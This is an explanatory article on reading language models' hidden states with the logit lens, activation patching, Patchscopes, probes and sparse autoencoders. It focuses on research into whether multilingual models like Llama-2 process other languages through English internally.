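# Reading Intermediate Representations with Patchscopes, Linear Probes and Sparse Autoencoders Beside the Logit Lens

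## What does it mean to read an intermediate representation?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the text that follows. It converts each piece of text into a vector (a long list of numbers), dozens of layers change that vector in turn, and the model predicts the next word from the last layer's output. The vector for one position in the text after a given layer is called an intermediate representation, or hidden state. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations, have built several tools for getting readable information out of hidden states. The logit lens turns a hidden state directly into words from the model's vocabulary. Patchscopes, linear probes and sparse autoencoders recover other kinds of information from the same vectors.

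Reading an intermediate representation here means applying a function to a vector and interpreting the output, so the result depends on the function as well as the vector. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts this dependence ahead of its other principles for drawing conclusions about neural networks.

### One prompt, layer by layer

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, a list of French words with their Chinese translations, such as "neige" with 雪 and "montagne" with 山. The fifth entry stops just before the translation, at `Français: "fleur" - 中文: "` (中文 means "Chinese"). The correct continuation is 花, "flower".

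Llama-2 is a decoder-only transformer, the usual architecture for models that generate text. It first splits the prompt into tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. A token can be a whole word or a fragment of one. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a later Meta model, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). The model then looks up each token's embedding in a learned table. The embedding is a vector of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 and 8,192 in the largest.

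Now the layers begin, 32 of them in the smallest model and 80 in the largest. Each layer leaves the vector's length alone and adds something to its contents:

> h(i, j) = h(i, j−1) + f_j( h(1, j−1), …, h(i, j−1) )

Here h(i, j) is the hidden state at position i after layer j, and f_j is what layer j computes. Attention first brings in information from other positions, then a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. The list of inputs stops at position i because attention in a decoder-only model cannot use later positions. At the final quotation mark of the prompt, attention can draw on "fleur" and the four worked examples. At "fleur", the only information available about the coming request for Chinese is what the earlier examples suggest.

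Each layer only adds to the state, so the state after any layer is the original embedding plus the outputs of all layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

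After the last layer, m, the model rescales the vector (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each product is a logit, the raw score of one token, and it is high when the vector points the same way as that token's row. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the scores become probabilities:

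> p = softmax( W_U norm( h(i, m) ) )

For the flower prompt, the top-ranked token is 花. The model performs this computation at every position of the prompt, though only the prediction at the last position is used for the reply. When Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students, the participants found it confusing that a model predicts a next token after each word of their own input.

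### The logit lens

All hidden states have the same length, so a researcher can apply the final step to any of them. That is the whole of the logit lens:

> p = softmax( W_U norm( h(i, j) ) ), for any layer j

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, after trying it on OpenAI's GPT-2. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, and the post's plots show the top token at every second layer. Very early layers often give nonsense. Later layers give shallow guesses, perhaps the right part of speech, and then better ones that converge on the model's eventual output, often well before the final layer. In a passage containing "an aut…", for instance, the lens first shows "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive".

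The logit lens needs no training of its own because the middle of the network uses roughly the same coordinate system as the end. This is not guaranteed, as *interpreting GPT* points out, because a model could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes while each layer first rotated the vector in some arbitrary way. No information would be lost, but the lens would return garbage at every layer except the last. The post offers two reasons why real models don't do this. Each layer adds to its input, so it can easily leave most of the vector as it was, and the coordinates tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next. Training also usually penalises large weights (weight decay), which favours many small changes over a few big ones. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) writes the general formula for such lenses as softmax(W_U f(h)). In the logit lens, f leaves the state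 h unchanged, while in a trained lens, f is a map estimated from a text corpus.

Models are never trained to make their middle layers readable through the unembedding matrix. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) warns that logit lens output can therefore be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers, and analyzes only the last ten layers. The lens also scores only single tokens. To score a word of several tokens, *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) appends the word's correct tokens to the prompt one at a time and takes a new reading after each.

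The lens can also miss information that the model has. Nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that contains the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeats it, stopping just before "plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma" as the next word, but the lens ranks it low at that position until the very last layers. The model must have kept enough information about the word somewhere, perhaps at its earlier position, to copy it at the end.

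### Decodable, usable, used

Suppose a readout does return something, such as when the lens outputs "flower" or a classifier labels the subject of a sentence as plural. At least three different claims might follow, and people often confuse them.

The weakest claim is that the property is decodable, which means only that some readout can recover it from the state. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several disciplines talk about representation, gives the example of an encrypted file, whose contents anyone with the key can recover. A stronger claim is that the state holds the property in a form that the next stages of the system could use. The ingredients list on a cereal box is usable in this sense, even though many shoppers buy the cereal without reading it. The strongest claim is that the system causally uses the property, so that changing it in the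 state changes behaviour correspondingly, as when moving the needle of a fuel gauge to empty makes the driver look for a petrol station.

The word "representation" does not distinguish between these. In machine learning, almost any hidden state counts as a representation of the input. Some philosophers use the word more strictly. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criteria, which require both that a state bear information about a property and that the system use this information for its task.

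Information is easy to decode when the readout can be arbitrarily complex. Baker and colleagues observe that, given a powerful enough decoder, even the retina represents the identity of objects, because its signal already contains everything the brain needs to identify them. Researchers therefore usually restrict themselves to linear readouts, and treat success with one as a sign that the information is in usable form. This restriction is reasonable for transformers, since each layer begins with a linear projection of the residual stream, but the direction a researcher finds may not be one that any layer's weights project onto.

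*Learning to Read Out* (2026) documents such a mismatch in Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies throughout training. In Pythia-6.9B, the hidden states separate singular from plural subjects earlier in training than the model's output, or the same readout at any intermediate layer, expresses the distinction. A probe can learn whichever direction best divides the labelled examples, but the model's readout is limited to the difference between two rows of the unembedding matrix, one for each possible answer, and early in training that difference points elsewhere. The readout also lags in ordinary next-token prediction. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, pairing the smaller Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 256 with the unembedding from step 1,000, instead of their own, lowered prediction error by 1.50 nats. At step 512 the gain was down to 0.15 nats. The logit lens uses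 the same matrix, so it can miss the same information.

The difference between information a model could use and information it does use is harder to see. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) looked for it in a setting where they knew the right answer in advance. They trained tiny two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the correct order. Linear probes recovered the nesting depth from the hidden states, but deleting the directions that carried depth did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket cut accuracy on long-distance pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by about 1. However, other interventions suggested that the depth information does feed into the computation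 of that link. The experiment also does not show how often the same thing happens in large models.

The right answer can be decodable from a model's final layer even when the model gives a wrong one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on final-layer states from trials in which a model had picked the wrong candidate answer. In one condition, the probe recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate of chance.

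### Activation patching

The standard test for causal use is activation patching, in which a researcher copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another and observes the effect on the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt (the source) and saves the hidden states. She then runs it on the Colosseum prompt (the target), and it answers "Rome". Finally, she runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the hidden state at one layer and one position with the saved one from the Louvre run before the remaining layers run. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, that state carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks, and the rest of the model used it. Repeating this at every layer and position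 shows where the information matters.

Patching and the logit lens can give different readings of the same state. In an Eiffel Tower example from Lincroft and colleagues, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer 20 state at "Tower". When they patch this state into "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model answers "Paris", probably because the state carries several facts about the tower and the target prompt asks for a city.

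The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Copying a state from a run that shows some behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether the original state was necessary. The two tests can give different results. If the behaviour needs two components, repairing only one doesn't restore it, though damaging either breaks it. If either component is enough on its own, damaging one has no effect because the other serves as a backup. A patch can therefore have no effect even when the component it changes contributes to the behaviour. Real models contain such backups, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup replaced about 70% of what the disabled component had contributed.

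A positive patching result can also mislead if the reader takes it too broadly. A patch only traces what differs between the two prompts. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching will find the parts of the model that deal with the person, but not the parts that do the same job in both, such as recognising that the answer is a country. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that results also depend on the choice of metric and on how the second prompt differs from the first. Hu and colleagues add that an effect on the output shows that a component matters, but not what it computes.

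### Three other questions about a state

The other tools differ from the logit lens mainly in what we can learn from them. A Patchscope shows what text a model would produce about the state if prompted. Ghandeharioun and colleagues patch the state into a separate prompt, for example in place of the X in "Tell me facts about X", and let the model continue. A linear probe tests whether one can predict a particular named property, such as the language of the input, from the state. The probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled hidden states, and *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that its score depends on the classifier and the labelled data as well as on the model. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the state as a sum of a few learned directions, called "features", from a large dictionary. Hu and colleagues caution that no such decomposition is unique.

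### Why use several languages?

In English-only experiments it is hard to tell meaning from wording. If the lens shows "flower" while a model is about to write "flower", the hidden state might contain the concept or the next word. The two can be distinguished in experiments with more than one language, because "fleur", "flower" and 花 share a meaning but have no token in common.

This works only if each token belongs clearly to one language, which many don't: "an" is a word in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues therefore searched Llama-2's vocabulary for Chinese words that are a single token and have a single-token English translation, and found 139. For German, French and Russian they threw out words that begin with the same token as their English counterparts, which left 104, 56 and 115. At any layer they could then compare the probability of 花 with that of "flower" directly.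 (The two need not add up to 1, since the lens spreads probability over the whole vocabulary.)

Researchers can hold meaning fixed while varying other properties, such as word order or language. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) uses languages with different word orders. For example, the Turkish for "the woman closes the window" is "kadın pencereyi kapatır", with the verb last. For patching, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest taking states from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" and patching them into the English prompt. Any effect should come from the language, because the landmark stays the same. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) runs the lens and patching on the same multilingual prompts, so researchers can compare the layer where a language becomes decodable with the layer where it begins to affect the output.

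On the flower prompt, the logit lens shows English "flower" in Llama-2's middle layers before it shows 花. This alone doesn't establish the English pivot hypothesis, that a model handles other languages by passing through English internally. The lens shows what the unembedding matrix decodes from those states, and the hypothesis also requires that the model causally use the English representation.

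## What does the logit lens show on non-English input?

English makes up 89.7% of Llama-2's training text, German 0.17% and Chinese 0.13%. Because the corpus contains two trillion tokens, the Chinese share still comes to 2.6 billion, and the model can do simple tasks in Chinese. It could do this efficiently by working through English internally. Wendler and colleagues looked for signs of this in all three sizes of Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters).

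Wendler and colleagues used three tasks. The flower prompt is an example of the translation task. The repetition task has the same layout, but the two words in each pair are identical, so the model only has to copy. In the cloze task, the prompt describes something without naming it, for example as a common gift that grows in gardens. The answers came from their lists of Chinese, German, French and Russian words. At the last token of each prompt, they recorded the lens probability of the correct answer and of its English counterpart at every layer.

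When the answer is a Chinese word, neither it nor its English equivalent gets noticeable probability in the first half of the network in the translation and cloze tasks. Around the middle, the English word's probability rises steeply and then declines, while the Chinese word's slowly increases. The Chinese word overtakes the English one and rises sharply in the last five layers. The pattern holds for all three model sizes and for German, French and Russian answers. Mistral-7B, which is outside the Llama family, gave the same result. A French-to-Chinese prompt contains no English, so the model can't be repeating English words from its input.

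The exception is Chinese repetition, where the probability of the Chinese word rises alongside that of the English one, or even faster. The other languages still show English first when the model only has to copy, though less clearly than in the other tasks. Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenisation is the cause. All of their Chinese words are single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words, and the detour through English may be weaker when the answer is a single token. But Estonian doesn't fit this explanation. Only one of the 99 Estonian words they tried is a single token, yet in the repetition task Estonian overtook English in the middle layers, much as Chinese did.

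### Three phases and token energy

On translation into Chinese, the 80 layers of the 70-billion-parameter model fall into three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the lens output | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how evenly the lens spreads probability across tokens. A perfectly even spread over Llama-2's 32,000 tokens has an entropy of about 15 bits, so at 14 bits the spread is nearly even. An entropy of 1 to 2 bits equals that of an even spread over two to four tokens.

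Wendler and colleagues introduced token energy to measure how much of a hidden state bears on the next token. If all the rows of the unembedding matrix lay in a subspace, any part of the state orthogonal to it would add zero to every logit. Later layers could still use that part, but the logit lens would not show it.

In Llama-2 the rows span the whole space, so no direction is completely invisible. They are unevenly spread, though: about half of the principal components (the directions along which the rows vary, ordered from most to least) account for 80% of the variation. A state can therefore keep a great deal in directions that hardly affect the scores. Token energy, E, treats this as a matter of degree:

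> E(h)² = [ mean of cos²(h, u_t) over all tokens t ] / [ mean of cos²(u_s, u_t) over all pairs of tokens s, t ]

Here u_t is the unembedding row of token t, and the cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The divisor sets the scale so that an energy of 100% means the state lies as close to the tokens' directions as a randomly chosen token does. By this measure, most of what the middle layers hold has little to do with the immediate next token, and the energy reaches only 30% even at the end of the network.

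### An example with two words

Take an invented model whose states have three coordinates and whose vocabulary has two words. The first coordinate stands for language (negative for English, positive for Chinese), the second for the concept of a flower, and the third for anything else the model needs to keep. The unembedding rows are:

> flower = (−0.6, 0.8, 0)
> 花 = (0.8, 0.6, 0)

Suppose the state in a middle layer is (0, 3, 4). The logits are then:

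> flower: (−0.6 × 0) + (0.8 × 3) + (0 × 4) = 2.4
> 花: (0.8 × 0) + (0.6 × 3) + (0 × 4) = 1.8

The softmax turns these into 65% for "flower" and 35% for 花, so the lens shows English even though the state's language coordinate is zero. English leads only because its row has a larger concept coordinate, 0.8 against 0.6 for Chinese.

The third coordinate could encode the instruction "answer in Chinese" as 4 and "answer in English" as −4. Both scores would be the same in either case, so the lens would not show the difference, although later layers could act on it.

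By a late layer, the state is (4, 3, 0). The logits are 0 for "flower" and 5 for 花, so the Chinese word gets more than 99% of the probability. The token energy has risen from 60% to 100% because the late state lies entirely in the plane spanned by the two words' vectors.

### Concepts or English words?

In Wendler and colleagues' similar interpretation, the first 40 layers of the 70B model assemble word fragments into larger units of meaning and don't yet deal with the next token. The next 30 layers work in an abstract "concept space". The model saw so much English in training that English words lie closest to the concepts there and get the most probability. The last ten layers turn the concept into a word of the target language and discard information that is no longer needed, which raises the token energy. English would then be a semantic pivot, but the model would not write out an English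 word internally.

They prefer this to literal translation mainly because the token energy is low. If the invented model had literally produced "flower", its state would point along that word's row, as (−3, 4, 0) does. The logits would then be 5 for English and 0 for Chinese, with an energy of 100%. In Llama-2, the energy stays near 20% until layer 70, including in all the layers where English leads.

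This argument is weaker than it looks, because a model that had produced an English word and was also holding a lot of context would have low token energy too. For example, the state (−1.8, 2.4, 4) also points towards the English word, but with a large third coordinate added. Its energy is 60%, the same as the concept state's, and its logits are 3 and 0. Token energy measures how much of a state lies along the directions of tokens, but not which tokens they are.

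Another of their results gives some evidence that the middle states have a real English component. They drew a two-dimensional map of states and words for German-to-Chinese translation, with each state close to the words it makes probable. The English words form one cluster and the Chinese words another, and the states pass through the English cluster on their way to the Chinese one. The middle states therefore seem to favour English words in general, as well as the correct one. In the invented example, the middle state wouldn't favour an unrelated English word, because its language coordinate is zero. The map is approximate, and the researchers claim only that their account is consistent with the data. Patching experiments, which change the states, test that account more directly.

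### Whole sentences, and a steering test

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, applied the lens while four newer models wrote whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, which is closer to ordinary use than completing a list of word pairs. One prompt was "Le bateau naviguait en douceur sur l'" ("The boat sailed smoothly on the"). Llama-3.1-70B continued with the water and the calm of the lake, then began a sentence about the sun. The lens showed the English words for "eau", "lac" and "soleil" before the French ones, but no English for small words like "du" and "le". In a Dutch example, "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote the corresponding verb, "kweken".

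The researchers then had each model write 720 sentences and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the lens output. In Mandarin, it did for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Most of these words were nouns and verbs. In Llama and Aya, prepositions and determiners rarely appeared in English. The count records only whether the English word appeared, so it doesn't measure how probable that word was relative to others.

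The order of the models matches the number of languages that Schut and colleagues list for each: one for Gemma, five for Mixtral, eight for Llama and 23 for Aya. They note that this can't fully explain the order, because Mixtral and Llama differ even on French and German, which are well represented in both models' training. They also suggest that smaller models rely more on English, but Aya has half as many parameters as Llama and shows less English.

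Schut and colleagues also tested whether changing the states changes the output. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the hidden states while the model runs. To get one for love, for instance, you subtract the state for "hate" from the state for "love":

> v = h(love) − h(hate)
> h → h + γv

The number γ sets the strength of the steering. Schut and colleagues computed topic vectors from sentences in each language and added them while a model was writing in a chosen language. They counted a success if the model's sentence contained the intended word and didn't break down into repetition. Vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. They argue that the source language shouldn't matter in a truly universal space, and conclude that the models choose these words in English.

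The steering test is stronger evidence than the lens readings because it shows that directions found in English affect French or Dutch output. It is still compatible with a shared concept space. The models work best in English, so English sentences may give a cleaner estimate of a concept that all the languages use. Vectors for the same topic from different languages were also fairly similar, as you'd expect if they share a concept and differ by a language component. Schut and colleagues found such a component and take it as evidence against a universal space.

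### Which models show English first?

With non-English input, the logit lens shows English first in Llama-2, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1, and in Qwen-3 on most questions. In Aya-23, English is strongest, but other languages appear too. In LLM-jp, Chinese-LLaMA-2 and Bloom, the lens often shows another language first, or hardly any English.

*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three 13-billion-parameter models on Japanese. Llama-2 was trained on almost no Japanese. Swallow is Llama-2 with further training on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese, and LLM-jp was trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese. When the answer was in Japanese, the logit lens showed English in Llama-2's middle layers and a mixture of the two languages in Swallow's. In LLM-jp's it showed mainly Japanese, with almost no English in the repetition and cloze tasks.

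The three models had the same tasks, so the tasks alone can't explain the English lead. More surprisingly, LLM-jp's middle layers favoured Japanese over English when the target was Chinese, but English over Japanese when the target was French, though it had barely seen either target language. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a model uses whichever of its main languages is closer to the target. Swallow didn't fit this pattern when translating between French and Chinese, and the researchers could only guess why.

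Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, made a similar comparison with smaller models. Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a version of Llama-2 that its developers adapted to Chinese, showed Chinese in most layers even when translating from English. Llama 3.1-8B showed English until the final layers. In Aya-23-8B, whose developers trained it on a balanced mix of languages, several languages appeared in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, although the task was to translate English into Chinese. English was the strongest, but the source word in this example was English, so its presence isn't evidence that the model used English as an intermediate step. Across all 54 translation tasks, the output language affected the lens readings more than the input language did.

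Bloom and Qwen-3 differ more. Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LINGUAMAP*, gave both models exam questions in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. In Bloom-7.1B the probability of English stayed below 0.1 throughout. In Qwen-3-32B English was the most probable language until about layer 55, whatever the language of the question. But Qwen gave only 45% of its answers in the language of the question, so some of the English in its middle layers may come from answers it went on to give in English. Bloom used the right language more often (68%) but got only 16% of the answers right, so its results are poor evidence of how a model might solve these questions without English.

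Results are also mixed for newer reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, trained CAT-Thinking to do its working in Japanese, even on English questions. CAT-Thinking was built from Swallow, a version of Qwen-3-8B with extra Japanese training. On English science questions, the logit lens output at the first token of the working shifts to English in earlier layers for the original Qwen-3 than for the other two models. Swallow and CAT-Thinking look alike until the last few layers, where Swallow shifts to English and CAT-Thinking to non-English tokens. Jinnai also saw many Chinese tokens in Qwen-3 and Swallow, although both the question and the working were in English.

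Jinnai calls these readings suggestive, not causal. The choice of the first token also weakens them, because CAT-Thinking begins 99.6% of its traces on this benchmark with a Japanese request for permission to solve the problem. The lens may only be showing the start of this stock phrase, which would be little evidence of the language the model uses to work through the science.

### Latin letters that aren't English

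Some of what looks like English in the lens may be another language in Latin letters. *The Latin Substrate* asked models to transliterate words, which means writing them in another script while keeping their sound. When Llama-2-13B transliterates the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script of Hindi, the upper layers show "ka", "adu" and "va", the pieces of the Malayalam word "kaduva" in Latin letters, rather than the English "tiger". The Devanagari characters appear after these pieces, also in the upper layers.

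The study measured the share of steps at which a romanised fragment was the top token with a probability above 0.1. Romanised tokens appeared at a noticeable rate in the last ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B for Arabic, Telugu, Devanagari, Cyrillic and Greek target scripts. Llama-3.1-70B and two Aya-Expanse models showed the same pattern. Transliteration depends on how a word sounds, and its English translation doesn't provide that. The lens therefore seems to show an intermediate form that suits the task, which is a spelling in transliteration and a meaning in translation.

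The study found parts of Llama-3.1-8B that affect the choice of script. Copying the outputs of five late attention heads from runs on Hindi in Devanagari into runs on romanised Hindi switched the model's output to Devanagari every time when the copying continued throughout the generation, and in 36% of cases when it was limited to the first token. No small set of heads produced the opposite change, from Devanagari to Latin. These results show where the model chooses between scripts, but they don't establish that it needs the Latin spelling to produce another script, because the test didn't block the romanised form to see whether the transliteration would fail.

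### The case for language-specific processing

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) used the same lens and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about large models. In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, they gave three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks, one of which covers 122 languages. Every four layers, they compared the probability of the answer choices in the question's language with that of their English translations. Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B shifted to English in the middle layers and back towards the end. In Gemma 2 27B, answers in the question's language were more probable from layer 22 onwards, and the larger Qwen models tended the same way.

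On this view, large models have enough capacity to handle languages separately, but doing so makes them less consistent across languages. The English readings were generally more accurate than those in the question's language. On a commonsense benchmark with ten languages, models were less accurate in languages whose readings were further from English, with a correlation of −0.9 between distance and accuracy in all three Qwen models. The amount of training data in each language could affect both distance and accuracy, so Lim and colleagues also tried steering the hidden states. Steering towards English improved the smaller models, while steering away from it lowered performance.

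Other work connects English in the middle layers with correct answers. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada. The lens showed the correct "Ottawa" in the middle layers, but the model answered 多伦多, "Toronto". They trace many such errors to the final step, when the model moves into the target language. In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) found that when a model answers incorrectly in another language, its middle-layer states tend to be less similar to those for the equivalent English input.

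The disagreement is sharpest over Gemma 2 27B. It showed the most English of the four models in the study by Schut and colleagues, but Lim and colleagues describe it as working in the language of the prompt. Both groups used the logit lens, so the difference must lie in the task or the measurement. Schut and colleagues looked at free writing and counted any appearance of the English word. Lim and colleagues compared the probabilities of complete answers to multiple-choice questions. Such prompts normally list the options in the language of the question, so the model can copy them, and Wendler and colleagues found the weakest detour through English in copying tasks. Neither group ran the other's test on the model, so this explanation remains a guess, but because it is possible, the claim that "large models process each language separately" goes beyond what the readings support.

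### How the measurement changes the result

The choice between probability and rank alone can affect what the logit lens shows. Wang and colleagues tracked the rank of the correct answer among all tokens, in both the target language and English. In Llama-2-7B, both answers rise in rank from layer 12 and diverge only at layer 28, when the English answer begins to drop. In the small BLOOM-560M, they rise from layer 15 and diverge at layer 19. A concept shared by several languages would produce this joint rise, but a plot of probabilities can hide it because the softmax gives most of the probability to the few highest scores. A word ranked second among 32,000 tokens may get very little probability, even though the state points quite strongly towards it.

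Some words span several tokens, so Wendler and colleagues added up the probabilities of every token that could begin the word. For "flower", they counted "f", "fl" and "flow", although "f" could also begin "fish". They dropped words that share a first token with their English counterparts, such as the French "photographier". The French list therefore contains few of the words that look most like English, the ones where a French speaker might expect the two languages to share the most.

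Wang and colleagues show that scoring only the first token of an answer can be misleading. When prompted in Chinese for the continent Vinson Massif is on, BLOOM outputs 南美洲 (South America) instead of 南极洲 (Antarctica). The two answers share their first token, so a test of that token alone would mark the output as correct. Zhong and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, but long words then get lower scores simply because they have more tokens. Lim and colleagues correct for length by averaging over the tokens. This can favour languages whose words the tokeniser splits into many pieces, because the later pieces of a word are often easy to guess once the first is known.

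The tokeniser also determines whether the lens output is readable. *The Latin Substrate* takes its tiger example from Llama-2 because that model has single tokens for Devanagari characters. Llama 3 splits them into bytes, so the lens output becomes a string of fragments. In such output, a single-token English word is much easier to spot than a Hindi word in pieces, whatever the hidden state contains.

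Synonyms can also affect how strong a language appears. If the lens shows "blossom" and the researcher is looking only for "flower", English seems weaker than it is. Trinley and colleagues add up synonyms in all 13 of their languages and ignore anything below a probability of 0.1 to avoid false matches. The threshold also removes languages that are present but weak, and a language with a longer list of synonyms has more chances to reach it. Tamo and colleagues instead run a language identifier, a program that guesses the language from letter patterns, on whatever the lens returns. This works for any text and needs no list of words, but the program divides its probability among real languages even when the lens output is nonsense, as it often is in early layers.

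Some words are spelled the same in two languages, such as "water" in Dutch and English. Schut and colleagues mark the share of their English count that such words could explain. Chinese and Japanese share thousands of characters, so Jinnai could only sort tokens into English and non-English. Zhong and colleagues chose pairs of words that Chinese and Japanese write differently, but the words in a pair can still share a character. "Principle" is 原則 in Japanese and 原则 in Chinese, which differ only in the second character.

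## How does a Patchscope read a hidden state?

A Patchscope returns text, whereas the logit lens always returns a ranking of vocabulary tokens. Ghandeharioun and colleagues copy a hidden state into a model that is partway through processing a different prompt, and the model continues that prompt from the copied state. Depending on the prompt, the output might be a repeated word, the currency of a country or a one-line description of a princess.

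### From source to target

To specify a hidden state, the researcher chooses a source prompt, a position in it, a model and a layer. For example, the prompt could be "Diana, Princess of Wales", the position its last token, the model Vicuna 13B (a chat model built on Meta's first Llama), and the layer 6. The researcher then runs the model on the prompt and saves h(i, j), the state at position i after layer j.

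Five more choices determine how to read it:

- the target prompt, which steers the model towards the kind of text the researcher wants;
- the target position, i*, usually a placeholder such as "x" at the end of the target prompt;
- the mapping function, f, which can adjust the vector on the way, though in most of the experiments it leaves the vector as it is (the identity map);
- the target model, usually the same as the source model;
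- the target layer, j*.

The patch itself is a single replacement, where h* is a state in the target run:

> h*(i*, j*) ← f( h(i, j) )

The target model processes the target prompt normally up to layer j*. The researcher then overwrites the placeholder's state with the mapped vector and runs the remaining layers. These layers don't receive the source prompt, so anything they produce about Diana comes either from this vector or from what the target model learned in training.

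Activation patching uses the same replacement to find where in the network some information matters. In a Patchscope, the researcher writes the target prompt to make the model's output describe what the state contains.

### The logit lens as a special case

When the target layer is the last one (j* = m) and the map is the identity (f(h) = h), no layers remain after the patch, so the model only applies its final normalisation and the unembedding matrix. This is the logit lens. The target prompt makes no difference, because only attention could bring in information from other positions, and there is no attention after the last layer. The formula in *Patchscopes* omits the normalisation, but *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) includes it. If f is instead an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector), the same configuration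 gives a trained lens such as the tuned lens.

Several other methods fit the scheme. Attention knockout patches in a vector of zeros. In causal tracing, the target prompt is the source prompt with random noise added. Future Lens patches a state into a fixed prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", to read several tokens ahead. Linear probes don't fit, because their answers come from a separate classifier. Ghandeharioun and colleagues value the notation because it shows which combinations nobody had tried, but they don't count the notation itself as a contribution.

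Unlike the logit lens, a Patchscope that uses the same model and the same layer for source and target doesn't need the middle layers to share the last layer's coordinates. The vector goes in exactly where the next layer normally receives vectors of that kind. It would therefore still work on the imaginary GPT-2 whose layers rotate the vector.

### Three target prompts

| Readout | Target prompt | Target layer | Output |
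|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | any | last | ranking of tokens |
| Token identity | cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ? | same as source | one token |
| Attribute extraction | The largest city in x | each layer in turn | up to 20 tokens |
| Entity description | Syria: Country in the Middle East, …, x | same as source | short description |

The token identity prompt consists of random words, each followed by its own repetition, and ends with a question mark. The hidden state replaces the question mark, and a model that continues the pattern should repeat whatever word the state stands for. Ghandeharioun and colleagues give the example of a source text that begins "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret…". The state at "It" after four layers produces "Patchscopes", so by then the state seems to include the noun that the pronoun refers to.

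An attribute extraction prompt describes a relation and uses a placeholder, "x", for the subject. It contains no worked examples or list of permitted answers. To test whether the largest city of the United States can be recovered from the hidden state at "States", the researcher patches that hidden state in place of "x" and checks whether "New York City" appears in the output.

The entity description prompt contains short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung as examples. The model then writes a description in the same style for whatever the patched state represents.

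### "Diana, Princess of Wales"

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the entity description prompt to follow how Vicuna 13B works out who a name refers to. They took the state at "Wales" after each of the first layers and patched it into the same layer of the target run:

| Layer | Description the model wrote |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | Country in Europe |
| 4 | Title held by female sovereigns in their own right or by queens consort |
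| 5 | Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales (and later King) |
| 6 | Diana, Princess of Wales (1961–1997), the first wife of Prince Charles … |

At "Wales", attention appears to bring in the earlier words from right to left, so the description first fits the last word alone, then the title and finally the person. *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) reports the same order for other names. For example, when Pythia 12B processes "Alexander the Great", the description at layer 1 is of Great Britain. At layers 2 to 4, it is of the Wall Street crash of 1929 and Wall Street itself, apparently through an association with the Great Depression, and Alexander appears only at layer 5.

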